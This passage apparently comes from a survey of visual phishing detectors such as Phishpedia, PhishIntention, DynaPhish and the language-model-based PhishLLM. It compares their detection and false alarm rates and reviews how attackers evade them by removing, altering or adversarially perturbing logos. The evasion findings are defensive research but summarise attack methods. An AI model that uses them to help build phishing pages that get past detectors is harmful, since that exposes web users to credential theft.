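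Some phishing pages have no form but lead the victim to one. Among the 29,496 phishing pages from the Phishpedia study, 86.1% asked for credentials directly and 11.2% linked to a page that did. Most of the rest required another action, such as scanning a QR code or solving a CAPTCHA. When PhishIntention finds no form, it tries the links and buttons most likely to lead to a login page and analyses the pages that open. In a test, it found the route to a login form from 93.3% of 1,003 legitimate pages that had none.

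The main test used 25,403 phishing pages that asked for credentials directly and as many harmless pages. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, PhishIntention detected about 90% of the phishing pages, more than twice as many as Phishpedia. To reach the same detection rate, Phishpedia would have had to flag roughly one harmless page in ten. The test could not measure the search for login pages, because most of the collected phishing pages were no longer online.

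Liu and colleagues also collected 3,049 harmless pages that displayed well-known companies' logos in links, sign-in buttons or advertisements. Phishpedia flagged 45.5% of them and PhishIntention flagged 5.1%. VisualPhishNet, which compares whole pages, flagged 33.7%. In a smaller test by its designers, it flagged about 3%, but that test counted only matches to the company whose logo was displayed. Even with that difference, the larger test suggests that whole-page comparison flags such harmless pages much more often than the smaller test indicated.

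### When no brand matches

PhishIntention looks for a login form only after it has recognised a brand. If no stored logo is similar enough, it reports the page as harmless and stops, even if the page asks for a password. Phishpedia and VisualPhishNet also treat unmatched pages as harmless by default. Yuan, Rado and colleagues explain in *I can’t recognize (yet)* that this default avoids false alarms on sites outside the list of stored brands and on genuine pages whose brand has changed its logo.

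Treating every unrecognised page as suspicious would be unusable with a short list of brands. In a later test on 3,640 popular websites, Phishpedia and PhishIntention recognised the brand of only about 5%, so this rule would have flagged around 95% of the sites. Flagging only unrecognised pages with a login form would still affect a great many legitimate shops, schools and forums.

The price of this default is that every failure to recognise a brand becomes a missed attack. A phishing page has to pass three stages before the brand-domain check can catch it, so the detection rate is approximately

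P(brand is listed) × P(logo is found) × P(logo is matched)

where each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. In Phishpedia's own test, the first factor was 0.991 and the overall detection rate was 0.871, so finding and matching the logo together worked about 88% of the time. If only half of the attacks had imitated listed brands, the same networks would have detected about 44%.

An attacker needs to lower only one of these factors. If the detector recognises nothing on the list, the page gets through, even if it looks neither harmless nor like another company's page. The attacker can imitate an unlisted company, leave out the logo, alter it until the match fails, or hide it from the detector by cloaking.

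Lin and colleagues argued that these gaps were tolerable. They pointed out that most attacks imitate a small number of brands, because large, well-known companies are more profitable targets. They also found logos on 98.6% of 5,000 sampled phishing pages, and doubted that a page without a logo would fool many people, since visitors might not know which password to enter.

The argument about logos seems stronger than the one about brands. Victims need some indication of whose page they are on, but the company doesn't have to be famous if the attacker knows who its customers are. *Knowledge Expansion and Counterfactual Interaction for Reference-Based Phishing Detection* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported that a fixed list of brands could become 31.3% less complete in 15 days. In a later field study, 1,105 of 1,340 confirmed phishing pages imitated brands that were not on the standard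 list.

### Searching the web for unknown brands

DynaPhish is an addition to detectors such as Phishpedia and PhishIntention that takes over when no brand matches. *GoldPhish Using Images for Content Based Phishing Analysis* had already described a browser plug-in built on the same basic idea. The plug-in reads the text in a page's logo, searches the web for it and compares the top-ranked domains with the page's own. DynaPhish adds several checks and stores what it finds.

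DynaPhish first tests whether the unknown page belongs to an established site by searching for the page's domain and title. It trusts the page if the domain ranks among the top results and has existed for a long time. Phishing pages usually last only days, and none of 10,000 recorded ones met the researchers' definition of a popular page. When a page passes, DynaPhish adds its domain and logo to the reference list.

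If the page fails this test, DynaPhish sends the logo to a Google service that identifies brands. It then searches for the brand's name and compares the logos on the top results with the one on the page. If one matches, DynaPhish adds that site's domain and logo to the list, and the unknown page is now a mismatch. For example, a fake page for a regional bank would lead DynaPhish to the bank's real website.

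When a page shows no brand, DynaPhish fills in its forms with invented credentials. A genuine site should reject a username that does not exist, but many phishing pages accept it. DynaPhish flags a page that accepts the credentials or redirects to another domain with the same logo. A phishing page could evade the first check by showing an error message after recording the password, though the researchers think this might make victims suspicious.

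For their tests, Liu and colleagues needed phishing pages that still responded, so they collected 6,344 phishing kits, the packages of code that attackers use to set up their pages. They removed the code that sent stolen data to the attackers, then ran the kits on an isolated machine. The kits imitated 567 brands, 281 of which were not on the original list.

With the default, Phishpedia detected 44.8% of these pages and PhishIntention 41.0%, roughly half their rates on pages whose brands were nearly all listed. With DynaPhish, the rates rose to 74.0% and 68.6%. Phishpedia's precision fell from 99.9% to 99.0%, while PhishIntention's hardly changed.

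For PhishIntention, the additional brands accounted for only about 10 of the 28 percentage points gained. Most of the rest came from the test with invented credentials. Used alone, this test detected 43.0% of the phishing pages with no false alarms, slightly more than PhishIntention, and it did so without recognising any brand. However, running the kits in a laboratory favours the test, and it detected far fewer phishing pages on the live web.

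The searches also take time. DynaPhish initially added more than five seconds per page, but this fell to about half a second once the list had grown to several thousand entries. It found the right brand for 46% of phishing pages with textless logos, compared with 83% for logos with text.

### Asking a language model

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*, replaced the stored list with what a large language model has learned about companies and their domains from its training text. They tested their system, PhishLLM, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which could not process images, so the system had to describe each logo in words.

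PhishLLM uses one program to read any text in the logo and another to write a caption. For T-Mobile's logo, the results are the letter "t" and "a white letter t on a pink background". PhishLLM then prompts the language model with both results to get the brand's domain, and the model returns t-mobile.com.

Because language models sometimes invent answers, PhishLLM checks that the domain its model gives is active and searches Google Images for that domain's logo. It accepts the answer only if one of the images matches the logo on the page. On the 3,640 popular sites, this procedure identified 65% of brands and made almost no mistakes. Without the check, the share rose to 74%, but about a fifth of the answers were wrong. The model also identified 70% of brands on a set of much less popular sites.

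PhishLLM then compares the domain returned by the model with the page's actual domain. The model returns only one domain, so genuine pages could fail this comparison when a company uses several, as Citigroup does with citi.com, citigroup.com and citibank.com. PhishLLM treats a mismatched page as legitimate if Google has indexed its domain, except on web hosting services, where anybody can publish a page under a well-known domain. In a test on 300 domains from 100 companies with several domains each, this rule prevented every false alarm.

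This exception weakens the brand-domain check. If an attacker adds a phishing page to a hacked legitimate website, PhishLLM may pass the page because Google has probably already indexed the domain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such attacks from their threat model. This exclusion is large if attackers still use compromised sites as often as they did in the survey cited in the DeltaPhish study.

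The language model also uses the text visible in the screenshot to decide whether a page asks for credentials. This works in many languages, but it makes the attacker's words part of the model's input. If the model finds no login form, another network picks the buttons most likely to lead to one, much as in PhishIntention.

The main test used 6,075 of the phishing kits and the same number of harmless sites.

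| System | Source of brand knowledge | Detection rate | Precision | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | List of 277 brands | 43.9% | 92.5% | 0.3 |
| PhishIntention | List of 277 brands | 33.9% | 98.5% | 0.4 |
| Phishpedia with DynaPhish | List that grows through web searches | 74.0% | 99.0% | 5.3 |
| PhishIntention with DynaPhish | List that grows through web searches | 68.6% | 99.8% | 5.8 |
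| PhishLLM | Language model, checked by image search | 75.0% | 100% | 3.2 |

PhishLLM clearly beats the two systems with fixed lists, but its lead of one percentage point over Phishpedia with DynaPhish is weak evidence of better detection. The DynaPhish figures are identical to those in the 2023 study, which used slightly more kits, so they probably come from that study. PhishIntention's detection rate was 41.0% there, which suggests that results on nearly the same kits can vary by several points. PhishLLM's advantages in speed and precision are more convincing. It raised no false alarms on 6,075 harmless sites, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about one in 2,000 for sites like these.

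Even so, PhishLLM missed a quarter of the phishing pages. Some logos are too abstract to identify from a description, and sometimes the program doesn't find the logo. In both cases PhishLLM has no brand to compare with the domain, so it lets the page through, as Phishpedia would.

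## Detection and false alarms on real pages

Designers of phishing detectors usually choose their own test pages and the older systems they compare against. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors designed by others. They gave all seven the same knowledge of brands and ran them on the same collection of phishing pages. Most detection rates were well below the published ones, and several false alarm rates were far too high for practical use.

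### One test for seven detectors

Six of the detectors are PhishZoo, the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), VisualPhishNet, Phishpedia, PhishIntention and DynaPhish. The seventh combines a logo finder with Involution, an image-recognition network not designed to detect phishing. The researchers retrained the neural networks and used one list of 277 brands, with 3,064 logos for the detectors that compare logos and 9,530 screenshots for those that compare whole pages. An updated version of the list added 103 logos and 103 screenshots of the same brands.

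The phishing pages came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that pools reports from security companies, banks and internet providers. It listed 15.7 million addresses between July 2021 and July 2023, and the researchers' crawler could open 6.1 million of them. The researchers grouped the screenshots by similarity, kept the groups with more than 20 screenshots, and labelled each group by inspecting three of its pages. This left 2.16 million pages in 4,190 groups. A few groups held most of the pages, so the researchers took at most 1,000 pages from each group. The final set had 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands, and 312,355 of those pages imitate the 110 brands also on the reference list.

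DynaPhish's web searches would have cost too much on the full set, so a test that included it used one page from each group, 4,190 in all.

The harmless pages came from 100 websites, picked at random from the 1,000 most popular. The researchers collected 25 monthly snapshots of each from the Internet Archive, 2,500 in total. Only 14 of the 100 sites belonged to brands on the list.

These are the detection rates on the two large datasets:

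| Detector | Listed brands, original list | Listed brands, updated list | All brands, original list | All brands, updated list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 65.59% | 66.22% | 52.23% | 52.68% |
| Phishpedia | 74.46% | 87.97% | 60.97% | 70.47% |
| Involution | 81.31% | 84.77% | 64.02% | 66.67% |
| PhishZoo | 77.22% | 86.36% | 78.25% | 86.28% |
| VisualPhishNet | 39.09% | 40.58% | 40.13% | 41.33% |
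| EMD | 30.62% | 31.34% | 29.51% | 30.28% |

The smaller sample, with the original list, gave these results. The last column comes from the 2,500 harmless snapshots.

| Detector | Detection rate | Right brand, among pages detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaPhish | 22.03% | 97.94% | 0% |
| PhishIntention | 49.07% | 98.56% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | 57.16% | 92.36% | 16.24% |
| Involution | 60.57% | 97.32% | 3.96% |
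| PhishZoo | 76.13% | 9.59% | 93.92% |
| VisualPhishNet | 33.84% | 54.51% | 13.52% |
| EMD | 27.45% | 20.42% | 26.36% |

In their designers' tests, Phishpedia had detected 87.1% of phishing pages, PhishIntention about 90% and VisualPhishNet about 93%.

The false alarm rates are less certain than a sample of 2,500 pages would suggest, because the sample contains 25 snapshots of each of 100 sites, and snapshots of the same site tend to produce the same mistake. Phishpedia's 406 false alarms could have come from as few as 17 sites. Finding no false alarms on 100 sites is compatible with errors on up to about 3% of popular sites. When Ji and colleagues also tried the detectors on genuine pages from 110 listed brands, PhishIntention and DynaPhish each flagged three pages, and Phishpedia flagged eight. One cause was an incomplete list of domains, which included "santander" and "santanderresearch"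 but not "santanderbank".

The comparison also tests each detector at a single threshold, in most cases taken from earlier work. Phishpedia would raise fewer false alarms at a stricter threshold, but the study does not report how many phishing pages it would then miss. The study therefore lacks the detection rates at fixed false alarm rates that Divakaran and Oest recommend.

### A high detection rate from a useless detector

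PhishZoo had the highest detection rate in the sample test, by more than 15 percentage points, but it also flagged 93.92% of the harmless pages. It flagged a smaller share of the phishing pages, so on this data an alarm from PhishZoo was weak evidence that the page was safe.

PhishZoo picked keywords from a page's address and HTML, sometimes ones as common as "the" and "in". Its SIFT matching then found enough similar points between the screenshot and some logo to raise an alarm on nearly every page. It also took 16 minutes per page. The low share of correctly named brands was a warning sign even without the results on harmless pages, because a match to the wrong brand still counts as a detection.

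EMD has much the same problem at a lower rate. It flagged 27.45% of phishing pages and 26.36% of harmless ones, little better than flagging pages at random. Ji and colleagues describe EMD and VisualPhishNet as more resilient to unlisted brands because their detection rates hardly changed when the test included such brands. That seems too generous to EMD, which had little ability to recognise even the listed brands. VisualPhishNet did flag phishing pages more often than harmless ones, but it named the wrong brand for nearly half of the phishing pages it detected in the sample, so it may partly be reacting to login forms in general.

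### Missing brands and old logos

Part of the drop in detection comes from pages that imitate brands not on the list. With the updated list, Phishpedia detected 87.97% of pages that imitated listed brands. The totals imply that it detected about 31% of the other 139,159 pages, which it could do only by matching a page to the wrong brand or by recognizing another company's logo on it.

Phishpedia's original list covered 99.1% of the attacks in its designers' collection, but here a longer list covered only 69% of the pages. The limit of 1,000 pages per group probably exaggerates the difference, because it removes many copies of the most common attacks. Even so, a list fitted to one collection may not fit another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *KnowPhish* that building lists by hand cannot scale to a large number of brands.

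Longer lists of reference brands may improve detection only modestly. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) tested Phishpedia and PhishIntention on 19,131 phishing pages from the first nine months of 2024. Only 53 of the 253 imitated brands were on the original list, and Phishpedia detected 35.23% of the pages and PhishIntention 27.91%. Ji and Kim then added 190 brands, all the missing ones except ten that no longer had active websites. Detection rose to 43.17% for Phishpedia and 31.83% for PhishIntention, so most of the misses must have had other causes. About 11% of the pages had no logo, and about half had no login form. The dataset also contains at most three pages from each group of similar screenshots, which gives unusual designs more weight than they have in actual attacks.

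A detector may also miss a listed brand because its stored logos for that brand are out of date. In the 2021–2023 data, adding 103 logos from archived versions of the brands' sites raised Phishpedia's detection rate on listed brands from 74.46% to 87.97%, or 42,207 more phishing pages. PhishIntention's rate rose by less than one percentage point. Ji and colleagues attribute this to its check for a login form, since a better logo match makes no difference if the page fails that check.

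Attackers may keep using a company's old logo after a redesign. Ji and colleagues inspected 1,000 pages that Phishpedia missed and attributed 194 of the misses to outdated designs. They therefore recommend adding new logos while keeping the old ones, although a longer list takes more time to search. The 87.97% is probably close to the best case for list maintenance, because the researchers updated the list after the attacks. In live use, updates would lag behind redesigns.

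### What the extra checks cost

PhishIntention avoids many false alarms by checking for a form that asks for credentials, but 2,155 of the 4,190 pages in the sample had no such form. Every phishing page in the main test by PhishIntention's designers had one.

It is hard to tell how much the check lowers detection, because PhishIntention and Phishpedia also match logos differently. PhishIntention's detection rate was 8 percentage points lower than Phishpedia's on the sample, and 22 points lower on listed brands with the updated list. Testing on stored pages probably exaggerates the loss, since PhishIntention cannot click through to a login form on a site that has gone offline. In Liu and colleagues' own two-month trial on new websites, PhishIntention raised 139 false alarms, compared with Phishpedia's 1,033, and detected a similar number of real attacks.

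DynaPhish found fewer than half as many phishing pages as PhishIntention alone, although it should have found more. Ji and colleagues mainly blame a filter that looks for forbidden words in the titles of pages returned by DynaPhish's web search. The filter affected 1,841 of the 4,190 pages. DynaPhish also could not benefit from its test of submitting invented credentials, because stored pages cannot respond to them. That test had produced much of DynaPhish's improvement in its designers' experiments.

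Liu and colleagues, by contrast, reported that DynaPhish found on average nine times more phishing pages in a field study. That figure counts phishing pages found among new websites and does not measure how many attacks the system missed, so it does not directly contradict the 22.03%. Still, the two results differ too much for either to be a safe estimate of DynaPhish's detection rate in normal use.

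### Mostly false alarms

Precision also depends on how common phishing is. If π is the share of pages that are phishing, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 1 page in 1,000 is phishing, a set of 100,000 pages contains 100 phishing pages and 99,900 harmless ones. At its rates from the sample test, Phishpedia would raise about 57 true alarms and 16,200 false ones, for a precision of 0.35%, or one correct alarm in about 285. Involution would raise about 61 true alarms and 3,960 false ones, for a precision of 1.5%.

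PhishIntention's observed false alarm rate of zero gives it perfect precision, but the true rate is uncertain. If it were one in a thousand, PhishIntention would raise 49 true alarms and 100 false ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) argues that warnings on real banking or webmail pages may erode users' trust in a detector faster than an occasional miss.

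Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect on real data in *PhreshPhish*. They trained or prompted four models to classify pages from their address and HTML, then built test sets with different shares of phishing. With each model set to detect 90% of phishing pages, precision was between 90% and 97% when 24% of the pages were phishing, but between 3% and 16% when 0.1% were. They conclude that most of the strong results in the literature come largely from test sets with far too much phishing, and cite Phishpedia's test set, in which half the pages were phishing, as an example.

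More capable models would not necessarily solve this. In Ji and Kim's test, GPT-4.1 detected 93.86% of phishing pages from their address, HTML and screenshot, far more than Phishpedia, but wrongly flagged 2.88% of 243 harmless pages. If one page in a thousand were phishing, that would mean about 31 false alarms for each phishing page detected. GPT-4.1 also answered "uncertain" on another 22% of the harmless pages, so a browser that warned users in those cases too would interrupt them on about a quarter of harmless pages. The newer models that have replaced GPT-4.1 may do better, but with one phishing page in a thousand, they would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless pages for most of their warnings to be correct.

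### The harmless pages matter too

Phishpedia did much better in its designers' field trial than this calculation predicts. For 30 days in 2020, Lin and colleagues ran it on websites that had just obtained a security certificate. It raised 1,820 alarms, and 1,704 of them were for real phishing pages, a precision of 94%. Only 8 of PhishZoo's 1,000 most confident alarms were correct.

Such high precision requires false alarms to be extremely rare. In the same trial, PhishCatcher, a program that looks for suspicious addresses, flagged 1.4 million. If Phishpedia examined all of them, its 116 false alarms amount to fewer than one per 10,000 pages. The rate in the test by Ji and colleagues was about one in six.

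The likely explanation is that the harmless pages were very different. Many new websites probably have little on them, whereas popular sites are full of logos that a detector can mistake for a listed brand's. In a follow-up, Lin and colleagues found 43 harmless new pages with the logo of Google, Facebook or LinkedIn, and Phishpedia flagged 3 of them, or 7%. The false alarm rate therefore depends on where somebody uses the detector. Phishpedia looks useful for finding new phishing sites, but not for checking every page a person visits.

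*CyberCane* (2026) reports a similar problem with phishing emails. A detector tuned to allow 100 false alarms a day at a hospital receiving 10,000 legitimate emails could raise about 2,000 a day if the hospital's ordinary mail differed from the mail used for tuning. The same classifiers separated phishing from legitimate mail well when the researchers chose the thresholds using the hospital's kind of mail. This evidence comes from text rather than screenshots, but the same reason for choosing thresholds on realistic harmless examples applies to visual detectors.

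### Checking suspicious addresses first

A pre-filter that passes only suspicious addresses to the visual detector can raise precision, because it increases π, the share of phishing among the pages that the detector examines. Lin and colleagues found no phishing in 1,500 random addresses from the certificate stream, but they found 16 phishing pages in 1,500 addresses that PhishCatcher had selected. Phishpedia detected 14 of the 16 and raised 2 false alarms.

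At the sample-test rates, Phishpedia's precision would rise from 0.35% to about 3.7% if 16 in every 1,500 pages it checked were phishing. That would still leave about 26 false alarms for every true one. A pre-filter works best with a detector that already has a low false alarm rate.

The filter can also miss phishing pages. Suppose it keeps 80 of the 100 phishing pages and a tenth of the 99,900 harmless ones. If Phishpedia's rates stay the same, false alarms fall from 16,200 to 1,620, but true alarms also fall from 57 to about 46, so about 11 more attacks get through.

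A page's address may not be enough to decide whether to send the page to the detector. Only 5 of the 1,000 addresses that PhishCatcher rated most suspicious in the field trial were phishing, and Lin and colleagues concluded that a name resembling a known brand was not a strong sign of an attack. Dalton and colleagues found that the most common domains in phishing addresses often belong to legitimate services that let anyone publish a page, such as Vercel and Blogspot. If a filter skipped these domains, it would miss the attacks on them, but if it flagged them, it would send many harmless pages to the detector.

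### What reported addresses leave out

Every phishing page in the test by Ji and colleagues came from an address that somebody had reported. Many phishing pages are reported late or never. In the 2020 field trial, VirusTotal, which combines more than 70 security scanners, had not detected about two-thirds of the phishing pages that Phishpedia found. Pages that nobody recognises as phishing could well be harder for detectors too, but Ji and colleagues' test cannot measure this.

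The crawler then failed to open 61.1% of the reported addresses. Ji and colleagues attribute this to closed servers and network errors. Zhang, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *TraceScope*, suspect that many of these pages were online but used cloaking to block the crawler. Of 111 addresses submitted to their own system, 40 were offline. Another 18, about a quarter of the 71 active sites, worked for a person but blocked a standard automated browser. The sample is too small to estimate how many of the 9.6 million missing pages were cloaked, but it is a reason not to assume that all of them were offline.

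Even when a page opens, a crawler may record a takedown notice, a CAPTCHA or a harmless page shown only to visitors from certain countries, and the dataset will still label it as phishing. When Dalton and colleagues applied their cleaning process to two published datasets, they removed 65.5% of the phishing examples from one and 43.8% from the other. Ji and colleagues reduced this risk by inspecting pages from every group, but they also discarded groups with 20 or fewer screenshots. Those groups made up less than a tenth of the screenshots and may have included attacks aimed at small companies or particular people.

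Harmless pages are no easier to collect. *PhiShark2026* (2026) draws them at random from a list of ten million domains, which should represent ordinary websites better than 100 very popular ones. It also includes harmless pages from free hosting services, roughly in proportion to the phishing pages on each, so that a detector cannot succeed by recognising the host alone. Two security services check every page, but both can miss a new attack. *PhiShark2026* therefore does not treat these pages as proven harmless, and some apparent false alarms on such a collection could be correct detections.

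## Evasion by changing how the page looks

An attacker can keep a visual phishing detector from recognising a brand by changing how the page looks, usually by altering the logo. Many real phishing pages have visible changes, such as a missing or recoloured logo. Nearly all the evidence about pixel-level perturbations, however, comes from laboratories, and an attack that works there may still take more effort than it is worth to a criminal.

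### What the missed pages looked like

After comparing the detectors, Ji and colleagues examined their failures. For each of six detectors, they randomly selected 1,000 phishing pages that the detector had missed. All the pages imitated brands on the reference list, so a missing brand cannot explain the misses. The researchers could not isolate causes for the two detectors that compare whole screenshots, because too many parts of a screenshot vary at once. For the logo-based detectors, they sorted the pages by how they differed from the genuine brand. These are the main categories for three of them, as numbers of pages out of 1,000:

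| What the page looked like | Phishpedia | PhishIntention | Involution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo similar to the genuine one | 264 | 445 | 240 |
| Outdated logo | 194 | 154 | 102 |
| Different background behind the logo | 157 | 26 | 7 |
| No logo | 88 | 44 | 48 |
| Recoloured logo | 58 | 52 | 48 |
| Logo merged with other logos | 54 | 63 | 117 |
| Logo in a different place | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| Pop-up or blurring | 36 | 63 | 37 |
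| Extra text on the page | 13 | 36 | 153 |

Ji and colleagues call these categories evasion strategies, but they had to infer the attackers' intent from the finished pages alone. An outdated logo may just mean that somebody reused an old phishing kit, and the pop-ups include cookie notices. The counts also cover only pages that detectors missed. If attackers move the logo just as often on pages that detectors catch, moving it doesn't help them.

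The pages with similar-looking logos are harder to interpret. In 206 of Phishpedia's 264 cases, the program had found the right logo and the page had passed its other checks, but the match still failed. Of these, 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers might be adjusting logos to stay just under the threshold. This is weak evidence, because every missed page scores below the threshold by definition, and a logo that looks right to a person would probably score close to it anyway. Ji and colleagues also analysed one fake Facebook logo and found alterations in areas that could affect the model but that people might overlook, though we can't tell from one example how common such alterations are.

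About a third of PhishIntention's misses came from checks other than logo recognition, such as the check for a login form. It found the right logo on 377 of the similar-looking pages, but only 28 of these also passed the other checks.

Missing logos explain few of Phishpedia's misses. Phishpedia missed between 12% and 26% of the pages that imitated listed brands, depending on the reference list. If 8.8% of those missed pages had no logo, logo removal accounts for only one or two of every hundred phishing pages in the collection. The laboratory tests below show that removing the logo reduces Phishpedia's performance the most, so most attackers were not using their most effective option.

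### A hundred pages that confused a commercial detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched for deliberate evasion in the records of a commercial phishing detector. The detector combines several image classifiers that match logos, compare pages and detect input forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. It could not confidently classify 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most imitated sites, and passed them to human analysts.

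Two of the researchers inspected these screenshots until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. They had to look at about 4,600, so possible evasion made up only about 2%. The rest were unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo. Ordinary change was thus a much more common source of confusion, which fits the large number of outdated logos that Ji and colleagues found.

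On the 100 selected pages, the researchers counted these changes, sometimes several on one page:

- 25 had the company's name in a different style
- 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had cropping and 11 had a stretched logo
- 16 had no company name, 13 had no logo and 12 had a different logo
- the rest included background patterns, overlapping forms and misspelled login words

Many of these changes interfere with programs that read text in images, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing that looked like a computed perturbation, but say they cannot rule one out without asking the attacker. They think attackers are more likely to choose whatever works and takes few resources. In a discussion they quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argues that calculating a perturbation takes fewer resources than building a tool whose output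 is varied enough to leave no recognisable pattern.

The sample may have missed successful perturbations because it contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. The detector might have confidently classified a page with a very effective perturbation as harmless, so the analysts would never have seen it. The sample also comes from one detector in one month, before image generators became as capable and easy to use as they are now. It is good evidence that attackers used simple visible changes in 2022, but much weaker evidence that they used only those changes.

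### Attacks that researchers built

Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, trained a neural network to add faint changes to logos so that no listed brand reaches the detector's threshold, which lets the page through. They tested altered logos of 181 brands on four recognition models, including two versions of the one in Phishpedia. Their main measure was the fooling ratio, the share of altered logos that a model no longer assigns to any listed brand. With each model set to a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, their most effective network had fooling ratios of 42% to 95%.

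The ratio depended heavily on what the attacker knew. It was around 95% when the attacker had trained against the defender's own model. Against a different model, it could be as low as 42%, the result for Phishpedia's design. That is still a large share, since an attacker who fails with one altered logo can try another. However, Lee and colleagues fed the logos directly to the recognition models. On a real page, a program first has to find the logo and crop it from a screenshot, which may erase the faint changes.

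Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024), in *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, built on the idea that people overlook even large changes to a logo if it still seems to mean the same thing. They changed the fonts of text logos and used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce variants of picture logos in the original style. These variants differ visibly from the genuine logo, so filtering out faint noise is not enough to detect them. They tested complete phishing pages and evaded current detectors, both with and without knowledge of how the detectors worked.

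Phishpedia, PhishIntention and DynaPhish all include a defence against perturbations. To calculate a perturbation, an attacker normally works out how each pixel affects the model's output, then changes the pixels in the most damaging direction. The three systems make this calculation difficult by rounding the values that pass between the layers of their networks. In the Phishpedia and PhishIntention papers' own tests, this defence reduced the success rate of attacks to approximately zero.

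According to Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, those results were falsely reassuring. Rounding hides information the attacker needs but leaves the weakness in place, so an attacker who knows about the rounding can work around it. Some of the earlier tests also used attacks already known to be weak, and the PhishIntention study implemented one attack incorrectly. None of the three studies tested perturbations against the complete system.

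Roh and colleagues attacked the individual networks in PhishIntention and DynaPhish and succeeded 84.1% to 95.6% of the time, even with the rounding in place. They then attacked the complete systems in three ways: by preventing the detector from finding any logo or form, by fooling each classifier in turn, and by covering the logo. These attacks reduced the detection rate to between 3% and 33%.

These results show that the detectors are fragile, but two of the three attacks required full knowledge of at least some of the networks. Only covering the logo required no inside knowledge. The researchers also allowed some changes that a person could see, reasoning that nobody is watching when an automated detector takes its screenshot. The attacker could then remove the changes before the victim looked closely, which is close to cloaking.

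### Visible changes and perturbations on the same detectors

To compare the two kinds of change, Ji and colleagues collected the genuine login or main pages of 110 brands, altered the logos and put them back on the screenshots. They then paired the pages with lookalike domains, so a working detector should have flagged all of them. These are the detection rates:

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
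|---|---|---|
| None | 67.68% | 23.92% |
| Removed | 11.43% | 0.76% |
| Recoloured | 17.92% | 12.32% |
| Blurred | 32.20% | 9.24% |
| Different font | 34.68% | 13.17% |
| Different capitalisation | 35.56% | 11.07% |
| Replaced with another logo | 45.90% | 18.23% |
| Moved | 59.47% | 19.28% |
| Rotated | 65.87% | 22.79% |
| Pixel-level perturbation | 58.75% | 20.96% |

Removing the logo eliminated 83% of Phishpedia's detections, whereas perturbations eliminated 13%. For PhishIntention, the losses were 97% and 12%. Phishpedia still flagged 151 pages after logo removal, but most of these detections were accidental. It named the right brand on only 30 of the pages, presumably because it had matched something else on the others.

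Rotating or moving the logo did little to help the attacker, which suggests that the networks handle changes of position well. Replacing the logo with another one helped less than removing it. Phishpedia identified the right brand for fewer than 4% of the replaced logos it flagged, but a match to the wrong brand still raises an alarm.

Both detectors missed many of the unaltered pages. PhishIntention passes pages on which it finds no login form, and the test included some main pages. Ji and colleagues also found that both detectors' brand-domain checks compare only the main part of the domain name and ignore its ending, so a lookalike with the brand's exact name and a different ending can pass. The idea behind the check is still sound, but this flaw makes both versions of it less dependable.

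The small effect of perturbations seems to conflict with the results of Roh and colleagues. The results probably differ because Ji and colleagues calculated their perturbations on one model and tested them on others, as an attacker without inside knowledge would have to do. They also tested the perturbations that Lee and colleagues had developed. The most effective of these reduced Phishpedia's detections by about 22%, roughly half the fooling ratio that Lee and colleagues measured for the same design. The studies used different thresholds, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but the effect was clearly smaller when a program had to find the logo on a page.

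Pixel-level perturbations are therefore very effective for an attacker who has a copy of the detector but only mildly useful for an attacker without one. Removing the logo works in both cases and requires no calculation, so the choices that Apruzzese and colleagues observed seem sensible.

The comparison covers fewer brands in the rows for font and capitalisation, because those changes apply only to logos with text. Ji and colleagues altered only the logo and did not combine several visible changes, although real attackers sometimes do. They checked 500 of the altered images by hand to make sure that the changes were not too obvious, but did not test the images on users.

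Neither kind of change had much effect on detectors that compare whole screenshots. VisualPhishNet flagged 27.27% of the original pages, 26.49% of those with visible changes and 29.04% of those with perturbations. The Earth Mover's Distance flagged 50.00%, 48.81% and 48.16%, respectively. As in the test with unlisted brands, this stability is of little use, because the Earth Mover's Distance identified the right brand for fewer than one in five of the altered pages it flagged.

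### Whether people notice

An altered page is useful to an attacker only if it still deceives people, so Abdelnabi and colleagues assumed that attackers would avoid large changes to logos and colours. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* made a similar assumption in 2026, arguing that attackers have a strong incentive to copy a brand's visual identity faithfully. The real pages described above show that some attackers do not copy it faithfully. Whether they deceive fewer people as a result depends on the victims.

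Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people in the United States. Each participant rated screenshots of 15 pages showing well-known brands, knowing that some were phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among the genuine ones. The other half saw altered pages, some from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected and some that Yuan's team had made.

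| Phishing page | Share that participants recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered by real attackers | 63% |
| Altered by researchers, with typing errors | 85% |
| Altered by researchers, with extra images, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |

Attackers who visibly alter a phishing page to evade detection lose some victims, but not many. Participants failed to recognise 49% of the ordinary phishing pages and 37% of those that real attackers had altered. Both kinds of page would probably deceive more people in everyday use, because the participants were looking for phishing and people who are logging in usually aren't.

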